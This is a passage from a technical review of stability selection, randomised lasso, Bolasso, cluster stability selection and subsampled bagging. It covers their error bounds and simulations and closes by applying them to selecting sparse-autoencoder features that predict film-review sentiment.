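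Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. Ten irrelevant variables could each have a selection probability near 1 while hundreds of others are near 0, and the average would still be low. Meinshausen and Bühlmann say that exchangeability is not assured in real data, so they tested the bound on two real sets of predictors, the riboflavin genes and a set of DNA sequence patterns, with simulated outcomes. They aimed for at most 2.5 false selections, although their formula gives a bound of 4 for the settings they report, $q = \sqrt{0.8p}$ and $\pi = 0.6$. The actual number of false selections stayed close to their target, and the method found nearly as many true variables as the cross-validated lasso, with far fewer false ones.

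The bound is often so conservative that stability selection misses true variables. In Melikechi and Miller's simulation with 20 true variables, stability selection usually made no false selections but found relatively few of the 20. Werner (2022), in *Loss-guided Stability Selection*, found that on very noisy data the error control can be so strict that the final model is empty, and warns that irrelevant variables may then have higher selection frequencies than true ones. Werner therefore gives up the advance guarantee and chooses the threshold whose model predicts best on held-out data. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025), which also estimates the threshold from the data, notes that in hard problems even true variables may have selection frequencies below 0.5, where the original bound does not apply.

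Melikechi and Miller attribute part of the loss to using each variable's highest frequency, which ignores how the frequency changes as the penalty falls. They instead average a transformed frequency over the range of penalties. The transformation sets frequencies below 0.5 to zero, and they prove a much tighter bound with it. In a second simulation, with 15 true variables and a target of one false selection, the original method found 2 of the 15, and two versions of theirs found 6 and 8. The version that found 8 also made one false selection.

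Melikechi and Miller also argue that the choice of threshold matters. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report similar results for any threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, but Melikechi and Miller cite several later studies that found the method sensitive within that range, and their own simulation shows the same sensitivity. It therefore seems wise to report results at more than one threshold.

### Complementary pairs

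Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both of the doubtful assumptions by changing what the bound counts. They also draw half-samples in complementary pairs, fitting the lasso to both halves of the data each time, and recommend 50 pairs. The original theorem strictly applies only when the lasso is fitted to every possible half-sample. With complementary pairs, the inequality $2F \le 1 + J$ holds exactly for the pairs drawn, so the result is valid for any number of pairs, even one.

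Their bound does not mention true and irrelevant variables. It sorts variables by how likely the lasso is to select them on a half-sample of fresh data, and calls those with a probability of at most $\theta$ the low-selection-probability variables, $L_\theta$. If $\hat S_{\text{half}}$ is the set that the lasso selects on one half-sample and $\hat S_{\text{stable}}$ is the final set, then

$$E\,|\hat S_{\text{stable}} \cap L_\theta| \;\le\; \frac{\theta}{2\pi - 1}\; E\,|\hat S_{\text{half}} \cap L_\theta|.$$

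The proof is the one above without its first step, which argued that $r$ is small for irrelevant variables. That step is unnecessary here because every variable in $L_\theta$ has a small $r$ by definition. The natural choice is $\theta = q/p$, the average selection probability, which makes the right-hand side at most $q^2/((2\pi-1)p)$, the same bound as before. A companion bound limits the number of high-probability variables the method misses, but it holds only for thresholds below one half.

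Shah and Samworth also tightened the bound by replacing Markov's inequality with a sharper one that applies when the distribution of $J$ has a single peak. Markov's inequality is exact only when $J$ is always either 0 or $2\pi - 1$, and nothing like that appears in their simulations. The table gives both limits for their example with 50 pairs, in which the lasso selects 50 of 1,000 variables.

| Threshold $\pi$ | Limit without assumptions | Limit if $J$ has a single peak |
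|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

A third version assumes a more specific shape, called r-concavity, and has no closed formula. In the paper's simulations, this version nearly always recovered more than 75% of the true variables that an ideal threshold would have found. It exceeded its limit only once, with a value of 1.034 against a limit of 1.

The r-concave bound also improves results on real data. Shah and Samworth used the activity of 1,908 genes in 62 colon tissue samples to try to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. They limited the expected number of selected genes with a low probability of selection to 0.5. With eight genes selected per half-sample, they kept 1.1 genes on average under the assumption-free bound and misclassified about 22% of held-out samples. Under the r-concave bound, they kept 5.1 genes on average and misclassified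 about 16%.

Hofner and colleagues think the change of target weakens the guarantee very little. If irrelevant variables are exchangeable and the lasso beats guessing, all of them belong to the low-probability set, and the two kinds of error are the same. If an irrelevant variable correlates so strongly with the true ones that the lasso selects it more often than average, they find it hard to call that variable noise. This view is reasonable for someone who wants to predict, but a biologist looking for the gene that drives riboflavin production would be less satisfied with a gene that is merely correlated with it.

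### Variables that are reliably wrong

Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, simulated an example of that second case with 100 observations of 1,000 variables. Five uncorrelated variables mattered, one of them strongly, and ten irrelevant variables were correlated with those five just enough to break the irrepresentable condition (1.153 against a limit of 1). On average, the lasso selected the ten irrelevant variables in 47% of half-samples and the four weaker true variables in 56%. These frequencies are so close that a threshold can hardly separate the two groups. The complementary-pairs bound does not count the ten irrelevant variables as errors, because their selection probability is far above average. Subsampling does not remove the problem, because taking a different half of the observations leaves the correlations between the variables unchanged.

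Meinshausen and Bühlmann anticipated this problem, and their answer is the randomised lasso. In each fit it multiplies the penalty on each variable by a random factor:

$$\min_\beta\; \|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k \frac{|\beta_k|}{W_k}, \qquad W_k \in [\alpha, 1].$$

In the simplest version, $W_k$ is either $\alpha$ or 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, some variables get twice the usual penalty in a given fit and the rest get the usual penalty. A single fit like this would be useless on its own, but many of them show which variables the lasso selects regardless of which ones are penalized more.

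The three-variable example shows why. With weights, $X_3$ stays out if

$$\rho\left(\frac{1}{W_1} + \frac{1}{W_2}\right) < \frac{1}{W_3}.$$

With equal weights and $\rho = 0.6$, the condition becomes $1.2 < 1$, which is false, so the ordinary lasso always admits $X_3$. Now suppose we flip a fair coin for each variable to decide whether to double its penalty weight. If only $X_3$'s weight is doubled, the condition becomes $1.2 < 2$ and $X_3$ stays out. It also stays out if one true variable's weight is doubled too ($1.8 < 2$), but not if both are ($2.4 < 2$ is false). If $X_3$ keeps its normal weight, it always gets in. Ignoring noise in the data, $X_3$ therefore gets in with probability 5/8, while the true variables get in every time if $\lambda$ is small. A threshold of 0.9 now removes $X_3$. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulation of this example, with 200 observations and 200 variables,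 shows the same separation. In the riboflavin test, the randomised lasso with $\alpha = 0.2$ picked out all six real genes before any shuffled one.

They also proved a consistency theorem. It replaces the irrepresentable condition with one on sparse eigenvalues, which requires every sufficiently small set of columns to be far from linearly dependent. If $s$ variables matter, "sufficiently small" means up to $Cs^2$ columns for some constant $C$. Write $\phi_{\max}$ and $\phi_{\min}$ for the largest and smallest factors by which such a set of columns, each of length one, can stretch a vector of coefficients. The condition is

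$$\frac{\phi_{\max}(Cs^2)}{\phi_{\min}^{3/2}(Cs^2)} < \frac{\sqrt{C}}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa \ge 9.$$

Then, for a suitably small $\alpha$ and a threshold close enough to 1, stability selection with the randomised lasso has probability approaching 1 of keeping every variable whose coefficient is large enough and no irrelevant variables. This holds for every penalty above a minimum. Too large a penalty excludes some true variables but still lets in no irrelevant ones, whereas the ordinary lasso can select an irrelevant variable such as $X_3$ even at large penalties.

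The theorem requires values far from those used in practice. Because the columns have length one, $\phi_{\max}$ is at least 1 and $\phi_{\min}$ is at most 1, so its condition requires $C > 81$. The theorem also assumes $s \ge 7$, which makes $Cs^2$ larger than 3,900. A set of that many columns can be linearly independent only if there are at least as many observations, and the riboflavin data have 115. The theorem's $\alpha$ is below 0.014, while Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend 0.2 to 0.8. The theorem shows that random penalties can remove the need for the irrepresentable condition, but the case for using them on real data rests on simulations, where they helped most when many variables violated that condition.

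Nouraie and colleagues perturb the variables instead of the penalties. They add random noise to every entry of $X$, at 14 increasing levels, and average the selection frequencies over the levels. The impostors' selection frequency fell from 47% to 9% as the standard deviation of the noise rose to 0.5, while the weak true variables stayed between 54% and 62% up to a standard deviation of 0.4. At a standard deviation of 3, the weak true variables were almost never selected either.

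Their explanation is that noise in $X$ acts, on average, like an extra penalty on the squared coefficients (a ridge penalty), which changes the irrepresentable condition. An elastic net, which is a lasso with a ridge penalty added, excluded the impostors in the same simulations without added noise. So for the lasso, the improvement probably comes from the ridge penalty rather than the randomness. Added noise can also break the condition where it held before.

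### Keeping only what every refit selects

A year before stability selection, *Bolasso* (Bach, 2008) proposed a stricter rule. The Bolasso draws $m$ bootstrap samples, each with $n$ observations drawn *with* replacement, fits the lasso to each one, and keeps only the variables that appear in every fit. It then estimates their coefficients by ordinary least squares. Its selection step is stability selection with a threshold of 1 and bootstrap samples instead of subsamples.

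The rule relies on a particular rate for the penalty. Bach writes the lasso with the squared error averaged over observations and lets $n$ grow. If the penalty shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the lasso eventually selects every variable. If it shrinks more slowly, the lasso settles on one set of variables, which is correct only when the irrepresentable condition holds. At exactly the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, the probability that the lasso selects every true variable approaches 1 exponentially fast, while the probability of selecting any given combination of irrelevant variables stays strictly between 0 and 1. The true variables are then selected consistently across data sets and the irrelevant ones only in some, so intersecting the selected sets from enough fits leaves only the true variables. Bootstrap samples take the place of the fresh data sets this would otherwise require.

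Bach's bound on the probability of ending with the wrong support is

$$m A_1 e^{-A_2 n} + A_3 \frac{\log n}{\sqrt{n}} + A_4 \frac{\log m}{m},$$

where the $A_i$ are positive constants. The first term grows with $m$ because each extra fit is another chance to lose a true variable. The last term shrinks because each extra fit is another chance to expose a false one. No part of this requires the irrepresentable condition. In a simulation with 16 variables, 8 of them relevant, and 1,000 observations, Bach chose correlations that violated the condition. No penalty made the lasso reliably select the right eight, but the Bolasso with 128 bootstrap samples did so over a range of penalties.

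Requiring a variable to be selected in every fit is risky with less data. If the lasso selected a true variable with 99% probability in each fit and the fits were independent, the variable would have only a 28% chance of being selected in all 128. The Bolasso would almost certainly discard the weak true variables in Nouraie and colleagues' example, which were selected 56% of the time, along with the irrelevant ones. The theorem also assumes that the number of variables stays fixed as the data grow. Bach (2009), in *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap*, extends the method to high-dimensional data with a two-step procedure. Meinshausen and Bühlmann add that the Bolasso may select irrelevant variables if the penalty is too large, whereas their theorem for the randomised lasso rules this out.

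### Vote splitting

Stability selection counts how often each variable is selected, so when several variables carry the same information, it can discard all of them. Suppose a data set contains two almost identical copies of an important variable, and the lasso selects one of them in every half-sample. Small differences between the half-samples determine which copy it selects, so each has a selection frequency near 50%, and any threshold above one half discards both.

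*Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves that stability selection can rank a variable above two others that would each predict the outcome better on their own. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on a hidden variable $Z$ and, slightly less, on an observed variable $X_3$. The analyst also observes $X_1$ and $X_2$, which equal $Z$ plus a little noise. As the sample grows and that noise shrinks at a suitable rate, the first two variables to enter the lasso are almost certainly $X_3$ and one of the two noisy copies, each copy being equally likely. The selection frequencies of $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore tend to 1/2 and that of $X_3$ tends to 1, so stability selection ranks $X_3$ first.

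The effect is worse with more copies, because ten equally good copies get about a tenth of the votes each. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations of 100 variables: ten each correlated 0.9 with $Z$, ten weaker true variables and 80 irrelevant ones. Stability selection tended to leave out all ten copies, and for most model sizes it predicted worse than the plain lasso. For most model sizes it also gave the most consistent selections of any method they compared, because it kept leaving out the most important signal, so a high stability score does not rule out a serious omission.

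Their remedy is to count votes by group. The analyst first sorts the variables into clusters of near-copies. For each cluster $C$, the method then computes the share of half-samples in which the lasso selects *at least one* member:

$$\hat\Theta(C) = \frac{1}{2B} \sum_{b=1}^{2B} \mathbf{1}\{\text{the lasso selects some } j \in C \text{ on half-sample } b\},$$

where $B$ is the number of complementary pairs. In the two-copy model this share tends to 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already mentioned in passing that one could track a set of related variables this way. Faletto and Bien add a rule for what to do with a cluster that passes, which is to replace its members with a weighted average. The weights can be equal, proportional to each member's own selection frequency, or concentrated on the member that the lasso selects most often. If the copies are equally noisy, equal weights are best.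 If their noise levels differ, the best weights are inversely proportional to the noise variance, and selection frequencies gave a fair imitation of this in a simulation with five good copies and ten poor ones.

The complementary-pairs bound also holds when counting clusters instead of single variables, because its proof does not depend on what is being counted. The clusters can be formed in any way, as long as each variable belongs to exactly one.

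Forming sensible clusters is the hard part. Faletto and Bien gave the method the correct clusters in their simulations, but they had to estimate clusters from correlations when they used it to predict flowering time from 1,000 genetic markers in 1,058 samples of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. The version with frequency-based weights produced the best-predicting model on the plant data.

Larger clusters are also selected more often simply because they have more members. If the lasso selects each of 20 unrelated, irrelevant variables independently with probability 5%, it selects at least one of them in 64% of half-samples, enough to pass a threshold of 0.6. Selecting such a cluster would not count as an error under the bound, because its selection probability is not low.

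## When does a bagged lasso gain from smaller subsamples?

Stability selection and bagging both refit the lasso on many random resamples. Stability selection uses the fits only to count how often each variable is selected, while bagging averages their coefficients. In the main published simulation, making the resamples smaller than the full dataset improved this average slightly, and only when there were at most half as many rows as variables.

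### Averaging and voting

Liu, Chin and Tran (2018), in *Reducing Sampling Ratios and Increasing Number of Estimates Improve Bagging*, assume that the outcome is $y = X\beta^* + \varepsilon$, where $X$ has $m$ rows, $\beta^*$ holds the true coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw $L$ of the $m$ rows at random with replacement, so that some rows may appear more than once.
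2. Fit the lasso to those rows.
3. Repeat until there are $K$ fits $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_K$, and average them to get $\bar\beta$.

Ordinary bagging sets $L = m$. Liu and colleagues let the sampling ratio $L/m$ fall as low as 0.1.

A line of algebra shows what averaging achieves:

$$\|\bar\beta - \beta^*\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|\hat\beta_j - \beta^*\|_2^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|\hat\beta_j - \bar\beta\|_2^2.$$

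The first term on the right is the mean squared error of the separate fits, and the second measures how far they scatter around their average. Averaging the fits therefore reduces the error by exactly the second term, which is zero if all the fits agree.

But averaging enlarges the support. If each of $K$ fits selects $s$ variables, the average may contain as many as $Ks$. Suppose the lasso has a 5% chance of selecting an irrelevant variable in each of 30 independent fits. The variable then has a 79% chance of a non-zero coefficient in the average, although that coefficient will usually be tiny.

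The Bolasso votes by keeping only the variables that every fit selects, so it would almost certainly remove that irrelevant variable, but it often removes true variables too. Averaging is therefore better for estimating coefficients, and voting is better for producing a short list of variables.

### The error bound

The theory relies on the restricted isometry property (RIP). A matrix $X$ with columns of length one has this property at order $r$ if there is a constant $\delta_r < 1$ such that

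$$(1-\delta_r)\|v\|_2^2 \le \|Xv\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta_r)\|v\|_2^2$$

for every vector $v$ with at most $r$ non-zero entries. A small $\delta_r$ means that any $r$ columns are nearly perpendicular.

Candès proved that if $\beta^*$ has at most $s$ non-zero entries and $\delta_{2s} < \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$, then the error of a suitably tuned lasso is at most $C(\delta_{2s})\|\varepsilon\|_2$, where

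$$C(\delta) = \frac{4\sqrt{1+\delta}}{1-(1+\sqrt2)\,\delta}.$$

This factor is 4 at $\delta = 0$, about 8.5 at $\delta = 0.2$ and about 138 at $\delta = 0.4$.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to bagging. If $\delta_{2s}$ is at most $\delta < 0.414$ in every resample, then for any margin $\tau > 0$,

$$\|\bar\beta - \beta^*\|_2 \le C(\delta)\left(\sqrt{\frac{L}{m}}\,\|\varepsilon\|_2 + \tau\right)$$

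with probability at least $1 - \exp\!\big(-2K\tau^4 / (L^2\|\varepsilon\|_\infty^4)\big)$, where $\|\varepsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest single noise value. The proof applies Candès's theorem to each resample, whose noise has on average $L/m$ of the total energy (sum of squares). The identity above then shows that the average is no worse than the typical fit, and a concentration inequality shows that the mean over $K$ resamples is unlikely to be much above its expected value. More resamples raise the probability but leave the main term unchanged.

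According to Liu and colleagues, a smaller $L$ shrinks the noise term by a factor of $\sqrt{L/m}$, which is 0.77 when $L/m$ is 0.6. But it also leaves fewer rows, which generally makes the columns less close to perpendicular and raises $\delta$. An increase in $\delta$ from 0 to 0.08 would cancel the gain from the smaller noise term. They conclude that an intermediate ratio is best.

The first effect is probably an artefact. The theorem needs columns of length one, but the columns of a resample are only about $\sqrt{L/m}$ long. *JOBS* (Liu, Chin and Tran, 2018), a companion paper with the full proofs, rescales them to length one when computing the RIP constants but doesn't carry the rescaling through to the error. Lengthening the columns shrinks the coefficients, and returning the coefficients to their original scale multiplies the error by about $\sqrt{m/L}$, which cancels the supposed gain.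 The cancellation makes sense because dropping 40% of the rows removes about 40% of the signal energy as well as about 40% of the noise energy. With this correction, the bound seems to favour using as many rows as possible.

The proof also discards the scatter term when it replaces the averaged fit's error with the mean error of the individual fits. That term is the whole advantage of averaging, so the bound cannot explain why bagging would beat a single lasso.

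### What the simulation found

Liu and colleagues simulated 200 unknown coefficients, 50 of them non-zero, and filled $X$ with random normal numbers. They set the signal-to-noise ratio to 0 decibels (dB), so the noise was as strong as the signal. They tried 30, 50 and 100 resamples and ratios from 0.1 to 1, and averaged the results over 20 trials.

They also report accuracy in decibels. A score of $d$ means the squared error is $10^{-d/10}$ times the squared length of $\beta^*$, so estimating every coefficient as zero scores 0 dB.

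| Rows $m$ | Lasso | Ordinary bagging ($L = m$) | Bagging, best ratio | Bolasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 75 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 2.97 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 1.23 |
| 500 | 6.53 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 5.21 |
| 1,000 | 9.46 | 9.06 | 9.06 | 8.94 |
| 2,000 | 12.55 | 12.10 | 12.10 | 12.73 |

Reducing the subsample ratio to between 0.6 and 0.9 helped only with 50 to 100 rows. With 125 to 200 rows, bagging still beat the lasso, but a ratio of 1 was best. From 500 rows on, the plain lasso beat bagging. The Bolasso was hardly better than guessing zero with 100 rows or fewer, but it was the best method with 2,000.

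The paper reports improvements of up to 367% over the lasso and 24% over ordinary bagging. Both figures come from the 50-row case, where reduced-ratio bagging scores 0.56 dB, ordinary bagging 0.45 dB and the lasso 0.12 dB. Because decibels are logarithmic, two values near zero can have a large ratio even when the underlying difference is small. The lasso leaves 97% of the squared length of $\beta^*$ unexplained, ordinary bagging 90% and reduced-ratio bagging 88%. Reduced-ratio bagging therefore lowers the squared error by about 10% relative to the lasso and 2.5% relative to ordinary bagging, and all three estimates are poor.

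Reducing the ratio gained 0.01 dB at 75 rows and 0.03 dB at 100 rows, which may be luck. The best-ratio column gives the highest score over the ratios and resample counts tried, including a ratio of 1, so it cannot be lower than the ordinary bagging column. Liu and colleagues also chose each method's penalty by its average accuracy over the same 20 trials, which requires knowing the true coefficients.

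The exact-sparsity theorem does not cover the cases where bagging helped most. With 50 non-zero coefficients, it requires the RIP at order 100. If $X$ has fewer than 100 rows, any 100 of its columns are linearly dependent, so $\delta_{100}$ cannot be below 1. The theorem also effectively excludes a resample of 150 rows drawn from 150, because repeated rows leave only about 95 different ones.

The theorem probably covers none of the simulated cases. For 100 columns of random normal numbers, the upper limit in the RIP condition must be at least about $(1+\sqrt{100/m})^2$. At $m = 2{,}000$ this is 1.5, so $\delta_{100}$ is about 0.5 or more, still above 0.414. Liu and colleagues state that the RIP condition should hold in their simulations with many rows, but by this estimate it would need nearly 3,000 rows.

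Their second theorem, for general signals, allows $\beta^*$ to have more than $s$ non-zero entries. The user can then choose a smaller $s$, which weakens the RIP requirement, at the price of an extra error term,

$$C_0(\delta)\,\frac{\|e\|_1}{\sqrt{s}}, \qquad C_0(\delta) \ge 2,$$

where $e$ contains the true coefficients outside the $s$ largest. Liu and colleagues suggest this theorem for cases with too few measurements. In principle it fills the gap, but it doesn't help with 50 rows. Even $s = 1$ requires every pair of columns to have a cosine similarity below 0.414 in absolute value, and among 200 random columns with 50 rows, dozens of pairs exceed that. The extra term is also large. With $s = 10$ it would be at least about 14 for coefficients like the simulated ones, whereas an estimate of zero for every coefficient has an error of only about 7.

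### Where the gain comes from

Koriyama, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Asymptotics of Bagging Regularized M-estimators*, give a better account. They study subsamples drawn without replacement from data with independent normal predictors, and let the numbers of rows, variables and subsampled rows grow in fixed proportion. They derive the limiting error exactly, so nothing depends on a loose bound. For $K$ subsamples it is

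$$R_K = \frac{1}{K}R_1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)R_\infty,$$

where $R_1$ is the squared error of one fit and $R_\infty$ is the error that any two fits have in common. More subsamples always help, but with diminishing returns, and 30 of them already achieve 29/30 of the possible improvement. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that 30 resamples are enough for a satisfactory result.

A smaller subsample makes each fit worse, which raises $R_1$. But smaller subsamples also overlap less, so their fits generally have less of their error in common. Two subsamples that each contain 60% of the rows share 60% of their rows on average, compared with 30% for two 30% subsamples. *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* (Péter, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in estimating how many dimensions a data set has near a given point. It proves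 that, if the covariance between fits depends on their overlap in a suitable way, a lower sampling ratio lowers an upper bound on the variance left after averaging.

Koriyama and colleagues computed the lowest achievable error for signals with 90%, 50% and 20% of coefficients non-zero. Tuning the subsample size and the penalty together gave lower error than tuning the penalty alone on the full data at every ratio of variables to rows they plotted. The advantage was smallest for the sparsest signal. SAE codes are far sparser than any of these signals, though SAE directions are not independent random columns.

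Subsampling offers no such advantage for ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, because a well-chosen penalty on the full data works equally well. It can help the lasso, probably because the lasso selects variables abruptly. Any single fit either includes or excludes a variable near the threshold, but averaging many fits can give that variable an intermediate coefficient that no single penalty reproduces.

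Bagging does worse than the lasso from 500 rows on because the resamples are drawn with replacement. At a ratio of 1, each of Liu and colleagues' resamples contains only about 63% of the distinct rows, so no fit uses the full data. Without replacement, a ratio of 1 gives every fit all the rows, and bagging becomes identical to the lasso. When Liu and colleagues repeated the simulation without replacement, bagging caught up with the lasso on large data sets. On small ones, the best ratio fell to between 0.5 and 0.7. That is close to their earlier result, since a ratio of 0.6 to 0.9 with replacement yields about 45% to 59% of the distinct rows. When data are scarce, the best resamples therefore contain roughly half of the rows, the same share that stability selection uses for an unrelated reason.

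The benefit of averaging fades as rows accumulate, which matters for SAEs because their training usually has a great many activations available.

The best subsample size also depends on the penalty. *Bagging in overparameterized learning* (2022) proves that for least squares with a vanishing ridge penalty, the best subsample has no more rows than there are variables, even when the full data have many more. Koriyama and colleagues found the same numerically for the lasso with a vanishing penalty. Without an explicit penalty, the regularisation has to come from small subsamples.

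Someone who wants stable predictions has more freedom in choosing the subsample size. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) proves that averages over half-samples are stable for any underlying method. For example, with 1,000 rows and predictions between 0 and 1, deleting a random row changes the averaged prediction by more than 0.05 in at most 10% of cases. Smaller subsamples strengthen the guarantee but often lose some of the information in the data. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) finds in experiments that stability does not require heavy subsampling, and recommends choosing the fraction by trial and error. Neither result covers the list of selected variables, which can change even when predictions barely do.

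### Forcing the fits to agree

JOBS, short for joint-sparse optimization from bootstrap samples, keeps the averaging but prevents the support from growing. It solves all $K$ lasso problems together:

$$\min_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_K}\; \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|y_j - X_j\beta_j\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i}\sqrt{\beta_{i1}^2 + \dots + \beta_{iK}^2},$$

where $X_j$ and $y_j$ are the rows of resample $j$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the coefficient of variable $i$ in that resample. The penalty makes it cheaper for the fits to share a variable. If two fits both give a variable a coefficient of 1, the penalty is 1.41, compared with 2 for separate lassos. A variable therefore tends to enter all the fits or none, and averaging adds no further variables.

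In Liu and colleagues' simulations, JOBS reached a best accuracy similar to bagging's with smaller resamples. With 50 to 150 rows, it needed a ratio of only about 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for bagging. Their theorem for JOBS has the same main error term and RIP condition as the one for bagging, but gives a higher probability because $L$ replaces $L^2$ in the exponent.

However, the fits in JOBS are not separate, so they cannot simply run in parallel. The penalty also forces them to agree, so their agreement is not evidence that a variable would recur in new data. JOBS can therefore be used to estimate coefficients, but selection frequencies computed from its fits would be meaningless.

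### Smaller samples in stability selection

Voting can also use samples smaller than half the data. In *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014) proved a bound for thirds, quarters and smaller fractions. They split the data at random into $g$ disjoint parts, run the lasso on each, and repeat with new splits. A variable's selection frequency is the fraction of these lasso runs that select it. Melikechi and Miller later wrote that the theory of stability selection requires half-samples, which is true of the bounds they discuss but not of this one.

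Let $q$ now be the average number of variables that the lasso selects from one part, with $p$ variables, threshold $\pi$ and $V$ false selections as before. Under the assumptions of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem,

$$E(V) \;\le\; p\,\frac{g-\ell+1}{g\pi-\ell+1}\,\exp\!\left(-g\,D\!\left(\tfrac{\ell}{g}, \tfrac{q}{p}\right)\right), \qquad D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Here $\ell$ is a whole number between $gq/p$ and $g\pi$ (both rounded up), and the user can choose the value that gives the lowest bound. The proof follows the one for half-samples, with selection on at least $\ell$ of the $g$ parts replacing selection on both halves. Setting $g = \ell = 2$ recovers the half-sample bound.

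Suppose the lasso selects 28 of 1,000 variables from each part of the data, and the user will accept one false selection on average. If the data are split into halves, the threshold must be at least 0.89. It can fall to 0.60 with quarters and 0.46 with eighths. A lower threshold is easier for variables to pass, but smaller parts give the lasso less data. Beinrucker and colleagues expect all selection probabilities to move toward $q/p$ (here 28/1,000) as the parts shrink, so true variables become harder to tell from irrelevant ones.

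Smaller parts mostly did better in their experiments. In simulations with 500 observations and 1,000 variables, 20 of them relevant, they used the bound to set each threshold so that at most one false selection was expected. Quarters and eighths gave fewer false selections than halves on every data set, and more true ones on every data set except the riboflavin data. An eighth of the 115 riboflavin samples is only 14, which may have been too few for the lasso. The bound failed in two simulations with strongly correlated variables when $q$ was small, probably because the irrelevant variables were not interchangeable.

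Beinrucker and colleagues also found that stability selection did not reliably place more relevant variables in the top 20 than a plain lasso that selects many variables and ranks them by coefficient size. Where half-samples beat the plain lasso, smaller subsamples generally improved the result further, but the differences were small.

Like the half-sample bound, this bound does not cover subsamples larger than half the data. A user who bags with 70% subsamples could still count selections but would have no guaranteed limit on the errors.

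Beinrucker and colleagues also divide the variables at random into groups and run the selection method on each group separately. To see why this might help, they analyse a simple model in which each variable has a true score and the method picks the variable whose score plus noise is highest. If the noise often takes extreme values and there are enough variables, the method usually picks the one with the largest noise, and the choice becomes no better than random. Choosing from a smaller group reduces this risk. The problem does not arise with normally distributed noise.

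They tested the idea on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, using a selection method based on mutual information instead of the lasso to pick 1,000 of 48,416 image features. Splitting the features into ten groups lowered a digit classifier's error from 8.1% to 7.4% after 50 training rounds, and from 2.0% to 1.8% after 1,600. Using a tenth of the images in each subsample instead of half made no significant difference to the error but needed less memory. Splitting variables into groups is riskier when the aim is to identify the true ones. An irrelevant variable that correlates with two true ones may end up in a group with neither of them, and the lasso will then select it because nothing else in the group explains the outcome as well.

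## How can these methods be applied to a sparse autoencoder?

A researcher can apply resampling to an SAE in three ways. With a finished SAE, they can resample labelled texts to find the features that predict the label, or resample the coordinates of one activation vector to recompute its code. If they doubt the dictionary itself, they can resample the training activations and train new SAEs. The error bound of stability selection applies directly only to the search for features that predict a label.

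| Aim | Each half-sample contains | What to count | Same variables in every refit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a label | Half of the labelled texts | Features of one frozen SAE | Yes |
| Recompute one code | Half of the activation's coordinates | Features of one frozen SAE | Yes |
| Test the dictionary | Half of the training activations | Directions that each run learns | No |

### Features that predict a label

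Suppose a researcher wants to know which features of a GPT-2 SAE separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Each review is a row of the data matrix, and each of the 16,384 columns holds one feature's average activation over the review's tokens. Because the label has two values, the researcher fits a logistic regression with the lasso's penalty on its coefficients to predict the probability that a review is favourable. The SAE stays frozen, so each column represents the same feature in every refit.

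If the researcher lets 64 features enter on each half-sample and keeps those with a selection frequency of at least 0.9, the bound on false selections is

$$E(V) \le \frac{64^2}{(2 \times 0.9 - 1) \times 16{,}384} \approx 0.31.$$

The 64 here is a cap on the regression and is unrelated to the 64 features that the SAE activates on each token. A researcher who accepts one false selection on average could raise the cap to 114.

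The bound assumes independent rows, so each half-sample should contain only whole reviews. All the tokens of one review share a label. If a review's tokens were split between the halves, a feature that responds to the film's title could predict the label in both halves and still be useless for other films. It is also better to use reviews that the SAE was not trained on, because the dictionary then does not depend on the rows.

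The guarantee is conditional on the SAE's dictionary, because a feature counts as irrelevant if it adds nothing to the prediction once the regression has all the other features of that SAE. Another training run would give different columns and might produce a different list of selected features, with an equally valid bound. Selection also doesn't show that GPT-2 itself uses a feature to judge reviews.

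The nearest published work, Enkhbayar's *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), controls errors differently. It gives each feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which imitates the feature's correlations with the other features but has no link of its own to the label. Enkhbayar fits a penalised logistic regression to the features and copies together, then scores each feature by the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its copy. An irrelevant feature's score is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many of the large positive ones are flukes.

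Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences and a target of at most 10% false selections, and kept 129 of the 512 features tested. At that target, at most 11 features can have had an equally large negative score. The list is longer, but a 10% rate allows about 13 false selections among the 129, far more than 0.31.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it requires copies that reproduce the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar draws the copies from a normal distribution, but SAE strengths are never negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also tested only the 512 features with the highest average strength out of 32,768. This leaves out most rare features, and a tested feature may have passed only because it is correlated with an untested one. Enkhbayar concludes that 75% of the tested features are noise or spurious, but a feature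 can also fail because another feature carries the same information or because there are too few data to reveal a weak effect.

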